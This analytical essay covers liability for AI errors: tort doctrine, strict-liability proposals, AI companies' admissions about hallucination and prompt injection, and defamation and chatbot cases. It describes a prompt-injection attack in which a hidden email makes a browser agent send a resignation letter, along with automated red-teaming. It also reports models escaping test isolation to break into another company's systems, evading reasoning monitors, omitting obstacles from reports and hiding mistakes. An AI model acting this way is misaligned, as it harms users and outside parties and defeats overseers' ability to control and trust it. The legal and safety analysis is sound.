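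The Yugoslav authorities claimed they were powerless. The Court found this hard to reconcile with their known influence over the Bosnian Serb army, to which they had close political, military and financial links. They might not have known for certain that genocide was coming, but they could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and they had not shown that they tried to avert it. The Court found Serbia in breach because the authorities had the means to act and manifestly did not use them. Bosnia did not need to prove that they could definitely have prevented the genocide.

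The Convention binds states, not software companies, but the reasoning carries over well. A developer that did nothing about misuse could not defend itself merely by proving that no filter stops every disguised request. The relevant facts would be which filters, access controls and monitoring it could have used, and whether it used them. Nor would the victim have to prove that these measures were certain to work. (Tort law usually asks for more than this, since a claimant must show that the lack of care caused the harm.)

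Serbia's duty concerned crimes committed by others, so the closest parallel is misuse by a developer's customers. When the model itself produces the harm at an innocent user's request, the developer is closer to having caused the harm than to having failed to stop someone else, so a duty of conduct is harder to take for granted. The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Legislators could omit that condition from a duty for AI developers, so that a careless release would be a breach even if nobody was hurt.

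### Unavoidable risk in American tort law

A defendant is not negligent for failing to prevent harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Two other American doctrines deal with risks that care can't remove, and they reach opposite results. Both appear in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the judges, scholars and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. The Restatement is not binding by itself, but courts often adopt its rules.

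Section 402A makes commercial sellers strictly liable for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous. A note to the section, comment k, makes an exception for unavoidably unsafe products, which nobody can make safe for ordinary use with current knowledge. Its leading example is the rabies vaccine of its day, which sometimes had very serious effects. Because untreated rabies leads to a terrible death, selling the vaccine was justified despite the risk. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings.

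The exception suits a developer when a theorem rules out the safety guarantee, or while engineers do not yet know how to provide it. It offers less to a developer that knows a safer design but finds it too expensive. The product must also be useful enough to justify its risk, and for many uses of AI, going without the product would be far less serious than rabies. The exception matters only if the law treats the system as a product. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found little case law on whether software counts as one. The most common answer seemed to be that it does not, unless it is part of a physical product.

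Sections 519 and 520 concern abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under section 519, someone who carries on such an activity is liable for the resulting harm despite having taken the utmost care. The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for courts to consider:

- whether the activity creates a high risk of harm;
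- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A developer sued for negligence may bring experts to testify that no amount of care could have eliminated the risk. If the court believes them, the developer may win on negligence, but under the third factor the same testimony supports the claim that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Against that claim, the developer would have done better to show that careful companies can make the risk small.

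The two positions are compatible if the remaining risk is small. Almost every activity, including cooking, carries some risk that reasonable care can't eliminate, so the third factor can't be decisive without the first two. The theorems are therefore of limited help to claimants. The proof that no guard is perfect, for example, does not establish that any risk is high. Claimants would need measurements of how often the system fails and how much damage the failures do, and developers would need the same measurements to prove that the risk is low.

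### Should developers of frontier AI be strictly liable?

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems as abnormally dangerous. His main complaint is that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer carried out the standard tests and training before releasing a model, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

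That omission matters most when developers know the standard precautions are inadequate. Weil gives the example of someone jailbreaking a model and using it to run a huge internet scam. If the developer had taken all the usual measures, it would probably not be liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He makes the same objection to a proposal by Anthropic, which would have made developers liable for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practices and this contributed to the harm. Even the best practices available may not be good enough, in which case the responsible course may be to wait until they improve. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to wait, because it would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been.

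Weil's argument would therefore make developers pay for harm that results from the choice to deploy, which negligence law tends to leave out. Developers can meet this duty because they can pay damages, at least up to a point. Aguirre would use the same incentive to change what companies build. He proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with safe harbours for more limited and controllable ones.

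The objection from common usage is that AI is no longer unusual. Driving is dangerous too, but so many people drive that courts ordinarily judge drivers by negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that only a few firms develop and release frontier systems, so the activity could conceivably qualify as uncommon. The answer depends heavily on whether a court describes the activity as using AI, which is common, or training a frontier model, which is rare. But few companies manufacture cars, and that does not make car manufacturing abnormally dangerous. Claimants would do better to rely on the size of the risk than on the small number of developers.

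Precedent is a further obstacle. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable under this doctrine for dangerous objects that have left their control, so the doctrine fits the person who sets off dynamite better than the company that sold it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control and can cut off a dangerous customer, while one that publishes the model's weights gives up that control. Under the traditional rule, the second developer might well escape strict liability because it gave up control, which would be an odd result.

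The objection from social value is that strict liability would discourage useful AI products. AI may bring enormous benefits, and section 520 tells courts to weigh them. Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when expected damages approached the benefits, which is when society should want them to be careful.

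This reply works only if developers and customers receive most of the benefits. Suppose releasing a system produces $10 million of benefits and $6 million of expected harm, so society gains overall. If the developer and its customers receive only $4 million of the benefits, and the rest goes to people who pay nothing, full liability for the harm would make the release unprofitable. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) states that developers and customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. That is plausible for software that replaces paid work, but less so for a model that speeds up medical research. Even where the claim is false, subsidies for the wider benefits might be a better remedy than leaving victims uncompensated.

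Strict liability also works poorly for some kinds of harm. Weil accepts that it is unlikely to cover election interference or misinformation, or to make up for underinvestment in safety research, whose results everyone can use. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to, though they think courts could help fill the gap until adequate regulation exists.

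For the largest harms, "ought implies can" applies again, because no company can pay more than it has. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Once the damages would bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to prevent them from growing. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, and a developer can pay at most $10 billion each time, courts could in principle charge for a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil concludes that if near misses are rare, society may need regulators to approve models before release.

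Friedman proposes instead that the other frontier companies jointly pay whatever the responsible one can't, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would make more money available for compensation and give competitors a reason to watch one another, though even their combined wealth might not cover the worst cases. A bankrupt developer can't pay, but that too is often a result of its own choices, since it could have bought insurance, joined a shared fund or released a less dangerous system.

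## What do AI companies say they cannot guarantee?

AI companies describe the limits of their products in research posts, help pages and system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). Most of these admissions are based on experience with attacks and tests, and hardly any on an impossibility theorem. The company usually promises in the same document to keep reducing the failures.

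### Hallucination

In a September 2025 post on hallucination research, OpenAI rejected the view that hallucination is inevitable, though many people believe the company has admitted it. In the post, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model's share of correct answers was two percentage points lower, but it made about a third as many errors, so most of o4-mini's errors were not mathematically inevitable.

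The theorem is about base models, so the expectation that the assistants people use will keep making errors is based instead on experience with how developers score models. In the post, OpenAI promises to keep lowering the rate of confident errors but sets no target or date.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model acts against its user's interest by following instructions hidden in material it reads. Browser agents are especially exposed because they read web pages and emails written by strangers and can also click, type and send messages for the user.

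OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's own testing. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows the instructions and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI concludes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and that its nature makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". This is a suitably cautious forecast based on experience with attackers who adapt, and OpenAI offers no proof of it.

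In the same post, OpenAI commits to keep searching for new attacks. It has trained a language model to attack the agent. This model tries an injection in a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked and adjusts the surrounding safeguards. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions.

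A month earlier, Anthropic had similarly admitted that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Its evidence was a test in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. About 1% of the attacks on its best model still succeeded, which Anthropic called a meaningful risk. It promised further training, better scanning of incoming text, continued attacks by its own security researchers and regular publication of results. A help page for the browser extension also warns that using the extension "still carries inherent risks". The word "inherent" suggests a permanent risk, which measurements can't establish.

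Even if nobody ever solves prompt injection, developers and users can rule out some of its consequences. An agent without access to the user's email account can't send a resignation letter from it, whatever instructions a web page contains. The monitor that Amer and colleagues describe provides the same kind of protection, by stopping specified actions without having to recognise harmful text. But an agent without email access is also much less useful, so the obstacle to a guarantee here is mostly commercial.

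### Safety frameworks

The companies' general safety policies do not promise zero risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys it. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also applies during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework similarly left the approval of response plans to the company's own governance bodies. The companies set these duties of conduct for themselves and also decide what counts as sufficient.

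Some policies go further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of several companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to stop developing a model if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable protections are ready. A company that makes such a commitment accepts that not yet being able to build a safeguard may be a reason to stop.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard of evidence, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges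 that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is an engineering difficulty, and OpenAI says it is working on a framework to put the practices in writing.

In these admissions, no company gives expense as the reason for a limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does mention the "significant compute cost" of monitoring every use of tools by customers' agents, but as a cost the company has chosen to accept. Cost presumably influences other decisions too, but companies are unlikely to volunteer this, because "we could not afford it" is a much less attractive explanation than "nobody knows how".

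### Three ways to claim too much

In the statements described here, no company goes from "some errors will occur" to "we could not have prevented this error", although a company could stretch any of these admissions into an excuse like that. OpenAI has done the reverse after a serious failure. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure the full risk.

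Two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. In saying this, OpenAI admitted that the failure was avoidable. The claim rests on the company's own retrospective tests, and it is convenient for OpenAI because it reassures customers that the products they use were safer than the models in the laboratory.

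Another overreach is to apply a theorem about a broad class of models to a particular product. A company can benefit from this mistake even when others make it. The clearest example comes from readers of OpenAI's research, not from OpenAI. A library guide for students at Illinois Tech, a university in Chicago, says that "we now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". It cites the paper by Kalai and colleagues and a news article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". The guide's advice to check facts is sound, but the proof covers base models, not assistants that can abstain.

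Anthropic claims that no browser agent is immune to attack, but the test behind the claim covered four models, all of them Claude. The claim is plausible for agents that roam the open web, but an agent that could read only a short list of trusted pages might be very hard to attack. A general claim also makes a weakness look like a problem for the whole industry, which reflects less badly on the company that reports it.

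The third overreach is to infer from "the failure rate cannot be zero" that "it cannot be lower than it is now". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes this claim in the statements quoted here, and their own results would refute it. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports Anthropic's first figures for its browser extension, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for a later model. The table shows the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded before and after an improvement. The tests differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

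| Test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of Claude's browser extension (eWeek) | 23.6% | 11.2% | New safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser (Anthropic) | 7.6% | 1.4% | Better safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 in the browser, 129 scenarios (The Decoder) | 3.7% | 0% | Two added layers of defence |
| OpenAI's internal test of hidden instructions (OpenAI) | 3.77% | 0.21% | GPT-6 Astra replaced an earlier model |
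| Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts per scenario (OpenAI) | 27.0% | 8.5% | GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol |

In the Opus 5 test, one added layer scanned incoming text for hidden instructions and the other blocked dangerous actions. The 0% result is impressive but not a guarantee. If 1% of such scenarios would defeat the system, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 27% chance of showing no failures. Results also depend on the attacker, as the last two rows show. GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly every attack in OpenAI's own test, but did noticeably worse when Gray Swan, a security company, used attacks selected from its public contests and allowed 15 attempts.

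Failure rates can also rise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the models OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI had found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A company could not easily blame such a decline on a theorem when its previous model had done better. It could argue that the new model's greater capability made the problem harder, but it would need evidence.

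### The case for admitting limits

If a company can't guarantee safety, saying so is more honest than promising it. It also helps users decide what to do. For example, a user who knows that an email can hijack an agent may keep the agent out of her inbox. OpenAI published the resignation attack to help users and researchers understand the threat, and Anthropic says it publishes its results partly so customers can make informed decisions about deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that in September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future. If critics treated every such disclosure as a confession of wrongdoing, companies would have a strong reason to disclose less.

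This defence works best for specific admissions. A success rate against a described attacker lets a customer compare products and roughly estimate what might go wrong in her own use, whereas a warning about "inherent risks" gives her very little to act on. A specific admission also creates a record, so the company can't later claim it didn't know about the problem. But an honest admission doesn't settle whether the company should have released the product, and some companies have admitted a limit and announced a product's expansion on the same page.

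### When research and product statements diverge

In November 2025, Anthropic moved its browser extension from a research preview to a beta for all Max subscribers, although it had described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem". During the earlier pilot, it had said that it would have to fix some vulnerabilities before making the extension generally available. The beta did not break that commitment, because it was limited to one group of subscribers and the attack rate had fallen sharply. Anthropic said that the improvements had informed its decision, but it did not explain why the remaining risk, which it called meaningful, was low enough for the beta.

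In its post about Atlas, OpenAI describes the browser agent as one of its most general-purpose features and hopes that users will one day trust it as they would a highly competent colleague who understands security. But it advises them not to give instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which people would give a trusted colleague without much worry. For now, the agent's safe uses are considerably narrower than those OpenAI has in mind.

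The difference is sharper for GPT-6 Astra. On the launch page, OpenAI told customers that they could trust the model's judgement more than before and hand tasks over to it. Its evidence included a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra never went beyond its permitted targets in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48% of cases. The system card describes what appears to be the same test, but reports 55.4% for Sol when it reasoned for as long as possible. OpenAI warns in the card that Astra's clean result "provides limited evidence about other tasks", because the test involved only two planted services during unusually hard hacking problems. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limitations and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

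Both statements can be true, since "more than before" only makes a comparison. But a customer who read only the launch page would miss the results that matter most for delegating work. Astra still caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time in deliberately difficult workplace tasks with the default rules about when to ask for approval, and 4.3% of the time in the tests for unauthorised transactions. These results were large improvements on GPT-5.6 Sol's 8.0% and 7.4%, and OpenAI could have put them on the launch page next to the zero.

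OpenAI's statements about the pace of development are harder to reconcile with its releases. In September 2026, it doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI said was better than its predecessor at evading some of the monitors that read a model's reasoning. The release did not contradict the statement, because "much longer" sets no deadline. OpenAI could also reply that it would achieve little by slowing down on its own. Its paper on democratic governance calls for frontier companies and governments to control the pace together.

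In the same paper, OpenAI says that it does not want the perfect to become "the enemy of good" in regulation. That is reasonable, because imperfect rules can protect people while legislators improve them. The argument is less convincing as a defence of imperfect products, because the company that profits from the release also decides what is good enough.

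## How have courts treated errors that could not be ruled out?

A company largely decides for itself whether its product is good enough until someone sues. A judge then has to decide whether the company should be liable for an error it could not rule out. So far, these decisions have depended more on who was warned, who had complained and what the company could have checked than on whether errors are avoidable in general.

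### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the false claim about Mark Walters, was a friend of Walters and sat on the board of the gun-rights foundation that had brought the real lawsuit, against the attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI (2024) describes Riehl's exchange with ChatGPT in its brief for summary judgment. He first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation with only a link, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, it produced a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer, and on the next attempt it named Walters.

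Riehl knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. He searched for the supposed case, found nothing, and called the foundation's head, who told him the story was made up. Riehl published none of it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts, and neither could reproduce the error.

OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, wrote that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" in which a language model might make such an error. He also considered it technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of answers as the model generates them. He argued that any attempt to intervene in real time would undercut the main benefits of these models, such as producing new text in seconds. The first two claims are engineering judgments, while the third is about how a safeguard would make the models less useful. OpenAI's brief cites no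 impossibility theorem, although Kalai and Vempala had published theirs the year before.

White's phrase is about preventing every error, so it is little help in judging whether this one could have been prevented. When Riehl first entered the link, ChatGPT correctly answered that it could not open the document. If it had kept giving that answer, it would not have accused anyone. An expert for Walters could have asked why OpenAI had not trained it to do so, but Walters did not produce one.

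His lawyer relied instead on the decision to release the product. At the hearing, the ABA Journal reports, he appealed to what "a prudent man" would take care not to do. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by saying that it may not be true. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The brief also stated, wrongly, that OpenAI had not denied being negligent. OpenAI had devoted a section to the point and supported it with White's evidence.

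Judge Cason rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make errors is negligent in itself. The judge wrote, as quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, that under this argument a developer in OpenAI's position "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing liability for any mistake, however careful it was. The judge left open whether such a release could be negligent on other facts, and a claimant with evidence that OpenAI had ignored a better method would have presented a different case.

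Walters also faced a harder test than negligence. The judge found that he was a public figure, and American constitutional law requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI's constant warnings proved that it knew it was spreading falsehoods, while OpenAI argued that the warnings showed care. The judge sided with OpenAI because knowing that a system sometimes errs is different from knowing that a particular answer is false, and nobody at the company had seen the answer about Walters.

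OpenAI won because it had worked to reduce errors and repeatedly warned users, because the only reader was not deceived, and because there was no damage. The warnings included a line directly below the text box. According to AEI, an American think tank, the judge also counted ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link as a warning. That reply helped OpenAI, though it also shows that the model could give the right response.

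A case could easily end differently if the reader were a stranger to the foundation who believed the summary, or an employer who acted on it. Warnings are also a weaker answer to the person defamed than to the user, because the person defamed never sees them and cannot check the output before someone else reads it. According to Goldman's blog, the lawsuit was so weak that it offers only limited lessons, and if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is little point in bringing any. The blog also notes that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court then judges it.

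### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements that its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says these claims, and many of the sources given for them, are invented, and Google did not argue that the claims were true.

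On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The ruling was based on the complaint alone, before either side had to produce evidence. At that stage, a Delaware court accepts properly stated allegations as true and asks only whether the claimant could possibly win. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

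Google relied on *Walters* mainly for the effect of disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, when it knew what warnings Riehl had seen. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimer, and Google had not attached one. The judge could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them, and so declined to rely on them. A defendant that depends on its warnings will usually have to prove what they were. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024, but the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons.

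The larger difference from *Walters* is that Starbuck says he complained first. In December 2023 he posted about false output from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department. The second is dated two days before the earliest statement in the lawsuit and more than two months before the last.

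Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they identified. But it was possible that the letters described the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the tools, and that those people could have acted but did not. If Starbuck proves this, he will have evidence of actual malice that Walters lacked. Google objected that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but it cited no case requiring this. The objection may matter more later, when the parties have to show what Google could have done after each letter.

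Other parts of the complaint look weaker. Starbuck alleges that output from Google's AI stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and described a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams would not assume, before any evidence, that this output was also false. But a language model can generate false figures about its own use as easily as false criminal records, so Starbuck will need Google's internal records to support either claim.

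Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, and Starbuck alleges emotional distress, including fear of attacks on his family. Google may therefore gain little from arguing that no reader was deceived and no damage was done, though both points helped OpenAI in Georgia.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In Germany, two related publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When a user typed the name of one publisher, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had mixed up the publishers with other businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

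On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of the interim injunction that the publishers wanted (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. The court held Google directly responsible under a rule that covers anyone who causes an unlawful interference, regardless of fault. This rule is stricter than negligence, but the remedy was an order to stop, and a claim for damages under the German Civil Code would normally still require intent or negligence.

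Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because such a duty would be almost impossible to fulfil and would endanger a service without which people could hardly use the internet. An operator had to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation, and Google asked for the same treatment.

The Munich judges gave two main reasons for refusing. First, the overview arranged the material in its own words, rather than just pointing to other people's pages, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers therefore could not have obtained a remedy by suing the owners of those pages. Second, Google could check such claims, at least by comparing the overview with its sources, which is the safeguard Kalai and Vempala had suggested. That comparison would probably have caught this falsehood, though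 it would not catch one that the source itself contains.

Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because readers could look up the truth. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. This overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and it would lose much of its claimed usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

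At the hearing, Google said that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search at all. The court treated this as a factual claim about business viability that required proof, and answered that Google had neither explained it nor supported it with evidence. It added that people could search the internet without AI summaries.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Other German judges may not adopt it. Four days after that ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand such summaries to be drawn from other websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional distinction between publishers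 and intermediaries. The claims were different, though, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other.

The Munich ruling may also be overturned. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That may be true of the design, but the court found that in this case the most damaging connection did not appear on any of the linked pages.

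### A Chinese chatbot and a Canadian airline

The Hangzhou Internet Court came closer to the Georgia ruling in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A user had asked a chatbot about a university campus and received wrong information. When the user objected, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong. The user sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the offer did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot itself make legal commitments and the company had not made the offer.

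The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault. It held that a provider must prevent output that the law prohibits, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and take the industry's usual measures to make answers more reliable. The provider does not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate, so accuracy is a duty of conduct in the terms used earlier. The court found that the provider had met these duties and that the user had not proved any loss.

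Companies that use a chatbot to speak to their own customers may have less room for error. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, involved a man who had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

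Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

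The tribunal in *Moffatt* found Air Canada negligent, so it did not demand a perfect chatbot. But Air Canada had written the policy itself and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, while the developer of a general assistant has no list of correct answers for most questions. A business can also restrict its chatbot to approved text when customers ask about prices or refunds. If it lets the chatbot answer more freely, it is accepting more errors for a commercial reason, and *Moffatt* suggests that customers need not bear the cost.

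### Invented citations

Courts have been less patient with lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT for research and cited several decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge could not find the decisions, he and a colleague filed what they said was the text of them instead of withdrawing the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

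The lawyer said he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases, an excuse that has since become much harder to believe. In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London reasoned that because chatbots are known to produce false citations, lawyers who use them for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The court referred lawyers to their regulators.

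For lawyers who use AI, the fact that errors can't be ruled out increases the duty to check instead of excusing the failure. A lawyer can't stop a model from inventing a case, but can look up a citation in a few minutes. This duty is also easier to justify than a general duty on everyone to check every answer, because lawyers have the training and the databases, and they sign the document. None of this is true of a customer asking an airline about its fares.

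### What changes after a complaint

Before anyone complains, a developer has to guard against a vast number of possible errors. After a complaint, it has to deal with one known error, and none of the impossibility theorems prevents it from checking a single statement. The claim that it is "nearly impossible" to prevent every mistake is then irrelevant.

Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, and the company learned of the error only when he sued. Because he had not asked, he also could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law. The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court considered whether a duty to check might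 arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this, because Google had received a complaint and still had not compared the overview with its sources.

The court also refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Google had argued that it could not see at a glance whether the publishers were connected to the other businesses. The judges replied that Google could have found out from the pages it had used. Grünecker thinks this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose words the overview contains, because it affects how they handle every substantiated complaint.

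For a public figure in the United States, complaining to the company may be the only realistic way to prove actual malice. Adams notes that a claimant must show what the responsible people at the company knew. Nobody at Google or OpenAI writes an answer or reads it before the user does, and OpenAI suggested in its brief that a computer's output could hardly ever meet the actual malice test. A letter that describes the falsehood gives someone at the company knowledge of it, but Starbuck still has to show that his letters did so.

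Correcting a language model is harder than deleting a web page, because the model can repeat the same claim in other words, which a filter for the exact sentence would miss. Blocking every answer that contains the person's name would be far more reliable, but it would also remove true statements. The error in Munich was not permanent. Later overviews specifically warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, a change Google attributed to an update through machine learning.

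A duty to act on complaints also needs limits. People will complain about true statements that embarrass them, and a company that deletes everything on request would hide information that others need, so the Munich court's duty to check the statement is better than automatic deletion. A fair version would also give the company time to investigate. Two days may be too short for Google to do this for a letter like Starbuck's, but two months would be hard to defend.

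### Evidence of practice, not theorems

The cases differ in legal system, remedy and stage, so the table compares only what each court made of the same four matters.

| Case | Fault | Warnings | Prior complaint | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Claimant proved neither negligence nor actual malice | Helped OpenAI | None | Unrebutted evidence that OpenAI led the industry |
| *Starbuck* (complaint stage) | Actual malice possible | No evidence yet | Alleged, and important | No evidence yet |
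| Munich (interim injunction) | Not required | Users' ability to check was no defence | Made, and not acted on | Google could compare the overview with its sources |
| Hangzhou | Required, and not found | Required, and given | Not decisive | Usual industry measures were enough |
| *Moffatt* | Lack of reasonable care | Link to the correct policy was no defence | None | Airline did not show reasonable care |

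None of these decisions depended on an impossibility theorem. The Georgia court relied on an expert's account of what developers do and how well it works. The Munich court dismissed a claim of impossibility for lack of support.

A theorem would probably have changed little in these cases. The proven minimum error rate does not apply to an assistant that can decline to answer, as Riehl's did at first. The Munich overview misreported pages that Google's system had as input, and no theorem shows that such errors are unavoidable. A defendant could use a theorem to rebut a claimant who demands that a general chatbot never make mistakes, but the court in *Walters* had already rejected that demand without one. To defend a particular error, the defendant would still need evidence about the precautions available at the time, which a claimant's expert could contest.

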